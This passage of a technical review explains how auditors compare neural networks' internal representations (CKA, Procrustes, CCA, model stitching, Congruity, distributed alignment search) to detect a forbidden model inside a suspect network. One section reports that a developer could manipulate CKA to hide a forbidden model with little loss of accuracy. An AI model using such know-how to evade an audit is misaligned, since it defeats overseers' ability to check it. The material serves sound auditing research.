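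For Code 3, neither *a* nor *b* varies with *p*, so the score is 0. For Code 4, the unit *p* contributes 1 to the numerator and 10*a* contributes nothing. *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so its norm is about 100.005 and the score is about 0.01. A linear probe reads the forbidden model perfectly here, but an auditor who relied on this score would miss it.

Suppose the reference network uses Code 4 and the suspect's layer contains only 10*a*. The numerator is 100² = 10,000 and the denominator is 100 × 100.005, which gives a score of 0.99995. The auditor would report a near-perfect match with a forbidden model, although the suspect does not compute *p*.

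Both errors arise because CKA weights directions by their variance. Kornblith and colleagues show this by breaking each layer into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions that account for its variance. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components in the two layers, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the patterns they trace across the inputs, scaled to length 1, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

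In Code 4, 10*a* has 100 times the variance of *p*, so it almost completely determines the score. In Code 2, *p* accounts for a third of the variance, and the rest reflects which line is late. The tendency of easy features to take up more variance therefore affects CKA as well as RSA.

The RBF kernel only partly helps. With σ set to a fifth of the median distance between days, Code 2 scores 0.83 against Code 1, but Code 4 still scores only 0.06. Code 3, the copy of the delay reports, now scores 0.58. With such a small σ, almost any two different points have a similarity near zero, so any layer that clearly separates all four kinds of day would get about the same score.

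### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Two older measures treat scale differently. *Orthogonal Procrustes distance* scales both layers to the same total size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap. Its square is

min ‖*Y* − *XR*‖², taken over all rotations and reflections *R*,

which runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for unrelated layers. If one layer has fewer units, the auditor adds units that are always zero.

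*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of the units in each, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has one pair for each unit in the smaller layer. A common similarity score is the average of the squared correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score.

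| Layers compared | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 and Code 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Code 1 and Code 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code 1 and Code 4 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Code 4 and 10*a* alone | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1 |

Procrustes distance makes the same two errors as CKA, a little less severely. CCA finds *p* in Codes 2 and 4, but it also gives a perfect match between Code 4 and 10*a* alone, because Code 4 contains everything in the smaller layer. Kornblith and colleagues identified another weakness: CCA can find a perfect match between almost any two layers once there are at least as many units as inputs.

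### What CKA does well

Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design, which they trained from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five scores based on CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

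In a network eight times deeper than the basic design, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

A score of exactly 1 guarantees that one layer is a rotated (or reflected), evenly rescaled copy of the other, so any linear probe that works on one has an equivalent that works on the other. A low score doesn't rule out such a probe. For example, a linear map from Code 4 predicts Code 1 perfectly, although their CKA is only 0.01.

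How close to 1 CKA must be depends on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose a reference layer has 51 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, one of which is the forbidden variable. A suspect layer that contains only the other 50 has a CKA of √(50/51), or about 0.99, with the reference layer. The absence of the forbidden variable lowers CKA by only about 0.01, even though that variable has as much variance as any other direction in the reference layer.

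### Too few inputs, too many units

CKA can also be high for layers that have nothing in common. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give an approximation for the score of two tables of independent random numbers. When both layers have *P* units, it simplifies to

*P* / (*P* + *n* + 1).

With 300 days of data, two unrelated layers would score about 0.14 if each had 50 units and 0.93 if each had 4,000. Real units vary together, which usually reduces this upward bias, but an auditor of a large network should still expect some.

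The excess comes from comparing each input with itself. These comparisons fill the diagonals of the similarity tables, and they are large in every network. The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero, which gives tables *K̃* and *L̃*, and replaces HSIC with

[tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1**)/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)),

where **1** is a column of ones. The corrected score, called debiased CKA, can be slightly negative.

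Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction matters by comparing image networks with recordings of people's brains. When they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, ordinary CKA hardly changed, but debiased CKA fell to zero. With the real data, debiased CKA gave a small positive score for one of the two kinds of recording.

If the auditor sees only some of the units, the corrected score underestimates similarity, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. For example, two layers might match perfectly and each vary equally in 300 dimensions. If the auditor samples 200 units from each, their formula gives a score of about 0.40 instead of 1. An auditor with full access to the network can avoid this bias by using all the units. Chun and colleagues'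 estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and units, although a small bias remains.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They propose measuring the squared distance between the two centred similarity tables, which does have one, instead of the tables' cosine similarity. They don't claim that this distance is a better measure in general, and it treats layers that differ only in overall size as different.

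Even without bias, a score from a small sample can be unstable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image networks was stable with 10,000 images. With a narrow RBF kernel, the scores still varied slightly more at 30,000 images. The inputs don't need labels, but even unlabelled examples may be scarce for a narrow prohibited domain.

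Searching for the best match inflates the score further. An auditor who doesn't know where a forbidden model would be might compare all 80 layers of a suspect with all 40 layers of a reference network and report the highest of the 3,200 scores. That maximum will be higher than a typical score even if the networks are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and finding the maximum each time. The threshold τ is the value that only 5% of these shuffled maxima exceed. If the real maximum is *s*, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

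Calibration weakens some of the earlier evidence that image networks and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, it reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether the two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours.

Shuffling rules out only a match by chance. A suspect and a reference network that both represent line A's delays are related, so with a reasonable number of days the match between Code 4 and 10*a* would remain after calibration.

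### When the score changes but the function doesn't

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that when some of a layer's points move together relative to the rest, linear CKA between the original layer and the shifted one falls to a usually small limit as the shift grows. The direction of the shift doesn't matter, so the score can drop sharply even if the next layer ignores that direction.

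In one experiment, researchers took an image network's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved the points for one class without letting any cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving only one of the 10,000 points far enough also produced a very low score.

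The same weakness appears with the toy planner. Suppose both networks use Code 1 and the auditor tests 400 days, 100 of each kind. The suspect network has an extra unit that the next layer ignores. This unit is 0 on 399 days and 30 on the other day because of a malformed report. That one day lowers the score from 1 to 0.11. An auditor should therefore look for extreme activations before trusting a low score.

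Davari and colleagues also deliberately altered a trained network so that the CKA scores between its layers were all high, were all low, or formed a picture of a Christmas tree when plotted. When they manipulated linear CKA, accuracy fell from 85.9% to no less than 85.3%. A developer could therefore probably hide a forbidden model from this test with little loss of accuracy.

Davari and colleagues also found misleadingly high scores. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels and those of an untrained network, although the features in the three networks looked very different. Kornblith and colleagues had reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of this effect may depend on the design and the layer. Davari and colleagues don't advise abandoning CKA, and note that the shifts they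 studied may never arise in many applications. They recommend the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a network was trained, as is often the case for an outside auditor.

### When the function changes but the score doesn't

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested how much information a layer can lose before a measure detects the loss. They took the last layer of BERT, a language network, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the loss as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer in a network trained from a different random start was. At each stage, they also trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

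| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to prominent directions. It is more sensitive to deletions, but it exaggerates the effect of the random start. When it was used to compare two BERT networks with different random starts, their seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same network. An auditor using this measure might conclude that any two networks are different.

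Ding and colleagues then tested the measures more broadly. In each test, the reference was the layer or network that performed best on some task. They calculated the rank correlation between how far other layers were from the reference and how much worse they performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that greater distance always went with a larger gap in performance.

| What varied | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
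|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Random start and components deleted | Probe for sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Both training stages | Stress test on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Both training stages | Stress test on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

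CKA did best when the layers differed in depth and worst of the three when they differed in which components remained. Procrustes distance was the most consistent. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because it depends on the size of each component, while CKA depends on the square of that size, so large components dominate CKA more.

The most discouraging result for an auditor is that no measure predicted performance on the stress tests well. Those tests use unusual inputs, whereas the activations came from ordinary ones. A forbidden model that matters only in rare situations could be just as hard to detect from ordinary inputs.

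### The same score from a different organisation

Two layers can also have matching scores while their units divide the work differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave half of them an extra training objective that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

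To measure the change, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on how it responds to the inputs, and called this set of points the *encoding manifold*. It was continuous in an ordinary network but broke into clusters in the specialised networks.

| Measure, averaged over 20 networks of each kind | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
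| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of the clouds of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Some of this insensitivity is deliberate. A score unaffected by rotation must also be unaffected by some changes in which unit does what, and a ban on a forbidden model in any form should apply despite those changes. The result for blurred digits is more worrying, because the two kinds of network behaved differently on inputs left out of the comparison.

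Bertram and colleagues also compared small groups of units with the whole population they came from, in recordings from mice and in several artificial networks. In the recordings, a random 5% of the units was enough to bring CKA and RSA close to their maximum. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of what the other 95% add. If a forbidden model occupied a few units in a wide layer, removing it might hardly change the layer's similarity scores with other representations.

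### What CKA shows about unlearning

Researchers who study unlearning often use CKA to see whether a method changed a network's internal layers or only its answers. Yong and colleagues used it to compare unlearned networks with retrained ones. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares each unlearned network with both the original and a retrained one, because tests of outputs alone proved inadequate. *POUR* (2025) builds CKA into a single score for how well a network forgets the chosen material and preserves everything else. It uses CKA because the measure is unaffected by rotations and changes of scale, which can differ between training runs for reasons unrelated to forgetting. When no retrained network is available, it compares against the original.

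CKA results often suggest that unlearning is shallow. In *Erase at the Core* (2026), two methods removed 100 classes from an image network trained on 1,000, cutting accuracy on those classes from about 80% to below 0.5%. But the internal layers changed less than they would have if the network had been retrained without those classes. CKA with the original network was 0.94 for one method and 0.86 for the other, compared with 0.79 for a retrained network.

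But a high score doesn't prove that the forgotten material is still there. If developers removed *p* from Code 4 completely and left 10*a* alone, the layer's CKA with the original would be 0.99995. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports using text-only training to make LLaVA, a model that handles both text and images, refuse harmful requests. The success rate of harmful requests made through images fell from 86% to 1%, but the CKA between the model's activations on such images before and after training was still 0.95. CKA can't show whether the model still represented the harmful content and had stopped acting on it, or whether unlearning had removed something important that accounted for little of the variance.

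CKA can help an auditor decide where to look. In the same study, CKA with the original model stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell sharply only in the last few, mostly on harmful inputs like those used in the unlearning. If a developer claims to have removed a forbidden model and the scores follow this pattern, the auditor should start by probing the layers that hardly changed.

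## Comparing two networks by what their parts can do

RSA and CKA compare whole layers, so a large feature that a network never uses can hide a small one that it depends on. An auditor with a reference network can avoid this problem by moving part of one network into the other and checking whether the combination still works.

### Stitching two networks together

In model stitching, the auditor cuts each network at a chosen layer, keeps the suspect's early layers and the reference network's late ones, and joins them with a small connecting layer. They train the connecting layer and leave every other weight alone. If *f* is the suspect's early part, *g* the reference network's late part and *T* the connecting layer, the hybrid's output for an input *x* is

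*g*(*T*(*f*(*x*))).

The usual score is the hybrid's accuracy on new inputs as a share of the reference network's own accuracy.

*T* is nearly always a linear map, because a more powerful connecting layer could do the task by itself. The same map applies at every image position in image networks and to every token in transformers. The auditor can train *T* to produce the right answers, to reproduce the reference network's outputs, or to reproduce its activations at the cut, which is called *direct matching*. Only the first option needs labelled examples, since the reference network supplies the targets for the other two.

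Suppose the reference network uses Code 1, a single unit equal to *p*, and then outputs *p*. If the suspect uses Code 2, *T* can add its two units and the hybrid is always right. If the suspect uses Code 4, *T* can copy *p* and ignore 10*a*. Stitching therefore finds the forbidden model in both layers, even though their CKA with Code 1 was only 0.45 and 0.01. Stitching fails on Code 3, because no linear map of *a* and *b* gives *p*.

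In this example, though, the reference network has only a linear step left after the cut, so the hybrid is just a linear probe. If the reference network is cut so early that its remaining layers start from the raw delay reports, those layers compute *p* themselves, and any suspect layer that contains *a* and *b* will pass. So an auditor should also stitch from the raw inputs and measure how much of the score remains. As a similar control, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights and treating its score as a measure of unwanted learning.

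### What the connecting layer can do by itself

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) helped popularise the method, and many researchers have since taken a successful stitch to mean that two networks capture similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched successfully without capturing similar information.

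Researchers trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers through a connecting layer, which they trained and tested on the colour patches. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every joining point they tried, although none of its inputs contained a digit. The digit network's own accuracy on digits was 99%.

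Smith and colleagues next replaced the first network's activations with random clusters, which they made by picking a random point for each class and scattering noise around it. These also stitched successfully into the digit network. In a larger network trained on photographs, the random clusters gave less than 5% accuracy at the two earliest cuts, but 97% at the third and 100% at the last three. That network classified only 76% of real photographs correctly.

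They argue that the connecting layer needs only well-separated clusters, which it can map to whatever outputs the training labels require. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters together. They could even stitch a digit network to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 2. So a false alarm can occur if anything in the suspect's layer separates the days when riders switch from the other days in the auditor's sample. An innocent count of late lines would do this if no day in the sample had two late lines.

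In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a more basic check of whether each method rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. They used ten convolutional image networks and ten transformers, and also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers at the same depth across networks. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer.

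| Method | Same network: convolutional, transformer | Different networks: convolutional, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64%, 24% | 35%, 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by the hybrid's accuracy | 100%, 100% | 66%, 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by the fit of the activations | 100%, 100% | 93%, 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100%, 100% | 96%, 35% |

Stitching trained on the task often gave a layer a higher similarity score with some other layer than with itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could completely separate the connecting layer's output from normal activations, even though the hybrid's accuracy was usually excellent. The connecting layer had produced activations that led the later layers to the right answer but that those layers would never normally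 receive. When direct matching produced an accurate hybrid, the activations looked normal.

A match can be real even if it produces unusual activations. Suppose the suspect uses Code 1 and the reference network uses Code 2. Direct matching turns *p* into (*p*/2, *p*/2), which explains only a third of the variance in Code 2. On days when riders switch, the hybrid's activations are (½, ½), a pattern the reference network never produces. But the next layer adds the two units and gets *p*, so the hybrid is always right, and here it is right because the suspect computes *p*. An auditor who scored the fit of the activations would probably miss this match.

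Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity think training on the task is a suitable way to show that two layers are *not* functionally similar, since even such a permissive method couldn't connect them. Smith and colleagues object that the training may have missed a good map. An auditor can reduce this doubt by training the connecting layer several times with different settings, but Code 3 would still fail every time, even though the layer above it may compute *p*.

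### Adding inputs that the suspect cannot tell apart

Ordinary stitching tests whether the reference network can use the suspect's activations, but does not test which features of the input produced them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a version that takes those features into account.

Suppose a layer of the suspect contains only *a*, and the auditor's sample contains only days with no delays and days when line A alone is late. On these days *a* equals *p*, so ordinary stitching gives a perfect score. But the layer has the same activation when both lines are late as when only line A is late, while the reference network predicts that riders switch only when line A alone is late. If the auditor adds days when both lines are late to the training data, the connecting layer has to turn the same activation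 into two different answers, so the hybrid fails and the auditor no longer gets a false alarm.

Athanasiadis and colleagues generate such inputs automatically. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels over 200 steps until the suspect's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the original image. They then run the whole reference network on the adjusted image and train the connecting layer to reproduce the result. The targets have to come from the reference network because a correct label like "cat" contains no information about how that network responds to the adjusted image. They then test the hybrid on ordinary images. The connecting layer learns a useful map if the reference network responds to the adjusted images much as it does to the originals, but otherwise the map fails on ordinary images.

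They score the hybrid by how well its class probabilities agree with the reference network's. If the two lists of probabilities for an image are *q* and *r*, the agreement is

*q*·*r* / max(*q*·*q*, *r*·*r*),

which is 1 when the lists are identical.

In one experiment, the early layers came from a network trained on photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and the late layers came from a network trained on the same photographs without the pixel. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers, even with direct matching. With the adjusted images, agreement quickly fell to chance, but it fell much less for two networks that differed only in their random starts.

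In another experiment, the pixels appeared only in the data used to train and test the connecting layer, so neither network had learned to use them. Ordinary stitching still exploited the pixels, but the new method did so much less, often hardly at all.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also calculated CKA on both ordinary and adjusted images. With both CKA and stitching, the adjusted images revealed differences that the ordinary ones had hidden. The two measures still disagreed considerably in some comparisons, so neither can replace the other. The researchers find the stitching score easier to interpret because it measures agreement between outputs, whereas a CKA value has no such direct meaning.

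All of these experiments used image classifiers, and there was no independent standard of similarity to check the results against. The method can also miss similarity that exists. When one large transformer was stitched to itself and the connecting layer was trained on the network's outputs, training failed to find the obvious solution, a layer that changes nothing. Auditing a language model would also be difficult because text, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts.

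### Swapping part of a layer in both directions

Even a perfect stitch doesn't show that the suspect uses the forbidden variable. If the planner computes *p* in a unit that its later layers don't use, the connecting layer can still read *p* from that unit. Stitching in the other direction would test the suspect's later layers, but a reference network that only predicts riders doesn't supply the other information a timetable depends on.

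*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) replaces only part of each layer's activity. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the activity affecting its behaviour into a few coordinates. It then swaps the values of those coordinates between the two networks and checks whether each network behaves as it should with the new values. The score is the lower of the success rates in the two directions. Because the method also swaps values into the suspect, a variable that the suspect ignores should not help it pass.

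Grant tested this on small networks that read a sequence of symbols and had to produce the same number of responses. The swaps worked well between two recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one symbol to the next. They worked badly between a recurrent network and a transformer, although CKA and RSA indicated more similarity. The transformer recomputes the count at each step instead of carrying it forward, so inserting a new value at one step doesn't have the same effect. Both networks can count, so if counting were the prohibited domain, an auditor who took the low score as evidence that the transformer couldn't count would be wrong.

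In a more practical experiment, Grant further trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to produce toxic and non-toxic versions. Swaps worked better between two toxic versions than between a toxic version and a non-toxic one. This is close to what an auditor would want from a toxic reference network, but all the versions came from the same original model, and an auditor's suspect and reference networks may have much less in common.

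### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They call a human-readable description of a network's algorithm an *interpretation*, and any network that fits the description an *implementation* of it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations. Their theory is based on causal abstraction.

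Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called *Congruity*, uses a sample. An auditor would apply it as follows:

1. Make two variants of the suspect and two of the reference network by changing components that don't affect how they do the task.
2. Check whether the first suspect variant is at least as close to the second suspect variant as it is to a reference variant. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not.
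3. Do the same with the two networks' roles reversed.
4. Repeat this *n* times, add up the scores to get *s*, and calculate 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant should be no closer to its own relatives than to the other network's. Each check then scores 1 about half the time, so *s*/*n* and Congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own relatives, *s*/*n* is 2 and Congruity is 0. If 180 of the 200 checks in 100 rounds score 1, *s*/*n* is 1.8 and Congruity is 0.2.

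To measure how close two variants are, Sun and Toneva string each one's hidden activations together into *H*₁ and *H*₂ and calculate

max(min ‖*AH*₁ − *H*₂‖, min ‖*H*₁ − *BH*₂‖),

where *A* and *B* are the best linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This is the error in predicting one set of activations from the other, in whichever direction is worse. A single distance would be as hard to interpret as a single CKA score, but Congruity compares it with the distances among a network's own variants.

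### Sorting, counting and supplying a name

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity where they knew the right answer, on their six hand-coded networks for permutation detection, the task of checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the networks sort the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, and another checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. The other two networks count. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are the same.

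The method used to train the variants keeps each algorithm's internal steps the same. The variants had between two and six layers and between 32 and 2,048 units in each representation, so superficial similarities in design could not explain a match.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The scores therefore reflected partial similarity as well as exact matches, which would help an auditor whose reference network uses a related algorithm. But all six algorithms detect permutations. If that were the forbidden ability, the low score between the groups would lead an auditor with a sorting network as the reference to clear every counting network.

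They then studied the GPT-2 and Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the task of supplying the recipient's name. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model must continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the name that appears only once. Researchers had already found that models in the same family share a mechanism across different sizes, but that the two families use different mechanisms.

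For each model, Sun and Toneva identified which attention heads, the components that move information between words, mattered for the task. They made ten variants of the model by replacing the outputs of the other heads with what those heads produce when the two names are swapped, then compared the variants on 200 sentences. Average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which matches the known division in models ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the reason remains unclear.

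Again, every model in the comparison could do the task. The low score between the families is evidence that they use different mechanisms, not that either model can't keep track of who gave what to whom.

### Using these tests in an audit

All of these methods need a reference network that can run on the suspect's inputs. Such a network is easy to build for the transit planner. For human psychology, an auditor would have to train a network to predict people's reactions from the same inputs, and it would probably learn much more than psychology. A match might then come from grammar or general knowledge. It would help to compare the suspect with a second network that has the same general knowledge without a model of people, but the ban's supporters are still trying to build one.

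Stitching works better than RSA or CKA when the forbidden model occupies a small part of a large network, because the connecting layer can select a few useful directions and discard the rest. Congruity compares all the activations it receives, so the auditor must first isolate the relevant components.

Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding the smallest set of components that does a task. The auditor only has to find components whose removal makes no difference, and existing methods do that quickly. But the auditor also has to choose which behaviour the removal must leave unchanged. In the sentences about John and Mary, that behaviour was the model's answer. A planner's answer is a timetable, which depends on track layouts and driver shifts as well as on riders. If the auditor keeps every component that affects the timetable, most of the comparison will have nothing to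 do with riders. The auditor could instead look for components that matter when a second line is also late, since that is when a model of riders should change the timetable. This requires a good guess about how the hidden model would affect the output.

The theory behind Congruity is also weaker when the two networks do different jobs. Sun and Toneva proved that the distance between two interpretations is at least

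(*d* − *δ*₁ − *δ*₂ − *Δ*) / (*L* + 1),

where *d* is the distance between the networks' representations, *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ measure how poorly each network's layers and outputs predict each other linearly, *Δ* limits how far the two networks' outputs differ, and *L* measures how strongly internal changes affect the representations. If one network produces timetables and the other predicts riders, *Δ* may be so large that the bound is below zero and rules nothing out.

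Some evidence suggests that the method can still compare different tasks. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all kinds of text, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending marks, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar. But the baseline of 0.48 in this experiment is higher than the average of 0.43 among related sorting algorithms in the earlier one, so an auditor would need to find a new baseline for each pair of tasks.

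A low score is also hard to use because it depends on how finely the test distinguishes algorithms. Sun and Toneva proved that if nobody fixes the level of detail, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. In Congruity, the level of detail depends on the changes used to make the variants. Changing only the unimportant parts of a network that uses sorting will never produce one that uses counting, so the test treats the two as different even when the ban would treat them as the same.

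Testing a suspect network against several reference networks with different algorithms would catch more cases. But nobody has a list of the possible algorithms for a subject as large as human psychology, so a suspect network could score near zero against every reference network and still predict people well by some other method.

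## Causal abstraction: testing for a forbidden algorithm by intervention

*Causal abstraction* requires only a written description of the forbidden algorithm, not a reference network. The auditor changes the suspect network's internal state and watches the output, which directly tests whether a structure in the network plays the causal role of a variable in the forbidden algorithm.

### Why intervene

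A good probe score isn't enough to show that a network represents a feature. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. They explain that mainstream theories of representation set three conditions, of which a probe tests only the first. A pattern of activations must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to get the feature wrong.

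The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means switching off some units to see what gets worse. If an auditor switches off the first unit in Code 2, the planner goes wrong on days when only line A is late. This shows that the unit matters, but ablating a unit that only signaled delays on line A, and had nothing to do with riders, would show the same thing.

Replacing a value gives a more specific test. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activations with those from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the component carries information that the model uses to name the capital. The component has then also caused the model to make an error, which bears on the third condition.

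Neural networks suit this approach unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

### Causal models and abstraction

A *causal model* is a set of variables in which the inputs are set from outside and each remaining variable has a rule for computing it from the others. The forbidden algorithm in the toy example has the inputs *a* and *b*, the variable *p* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, and an output equal to *p*. A network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units, and its rules are the weighted sums and non-linear steps that compute their values.

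An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other rule alone. If we set *p* to 1 on a day without delays, the output becomes 1 while *a* and *b* stay at 0. An *interchange intervention* takes the new value from another input. The model runs on a *base* input *u*, but the variable *X* gets the value it has when the model runs on a *source* input *s*. In symbols, the result is

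*M*(*u*; *X* ← *X*(*s*)).

An *abstraction map*, τ, translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. For Code 2, it would add the two units to get *p*. The algorithm *H* is an abstraction of the network *L* if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

τ(*L*(*x*; *I* ← *i*)) = *H*(τ(*x*); τ(*I* ← *i*)).

On the left, we change the network and translate its resulting state. On the right, we translate the input and the change, then run the algorithm.

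Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. A simpler model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting one person's vote corresponds to nothing in the simpler model. This is a *constructive abstraction*, in which the detailed variables fall into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the simpler model, plus a group of leftovers that the simpler model ignores. Each group has its own map, so

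τ(*v*) = (τ₁(*z*₁), …, τₙ(*z*ₙ)),

where *v* is the whole detailed state and *z*ᵢ is the part of it in group *i*. Every possible intervention on the simpler model must also have a counterpart in the detailed one.

Beckers and Halpern wanted a strict definition because an earlier one was too easy to satisfy. Under the earlier definition, two unrelated models could each count as a transformation of the other if only a single input was considered and no interventions were made. An auditor who tries only a few swaps has a milder form of this problem, because many different algorithms will fit the results. Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers still disagree about which definition suits which purpose.

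### Distributed alignment search

Constructive abstraction assigns whole units to variables. But a unit in a trained network often contributes to several variables, so there may be no group of units that belongs to *p* alone. A *distributed abstraction* avoids this problem by first applying an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses the layer's activations in new coordinates. It then assigns those coordinates, instead of the units, to the algorithm's variables.

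Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS). Earlier methods had tried out candidate alignments one by one. DAS instead learns the alignment map by gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the error. Geiger and colleagues restricted the map to rotations (and reflections). An auditor of the transit planner would use it like this:

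1. Write the forbidden algorithm as a graph: *a* and *b* determine *p*, and *p* determines the output.
2. Choose a layer of the suspect and a number of coordinates, *k*, to swap.
3. Collect pairs of days. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would output on the base day if *p* had its value from the source day.
4. Run the suspect on both days and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the first *k* coordinates from the base day with those from the source day, rotate back, and let the later layers finish the run.
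5. Compare the suspect's output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement. The suspect's own weights stay fixed.
6. Once the rotation stops improving, test it on new pairs.

If *h*ᵤ and *h*ₛ are the activations on the base and source days and *R* is the rotation, step 4 replaces *h*ᵤ with

*R*⁻¹(*P*₀*Rh*ᵤ + *P*₁*Rh*ₛ),

where *P*₁ keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *P*₀ does the opposite.

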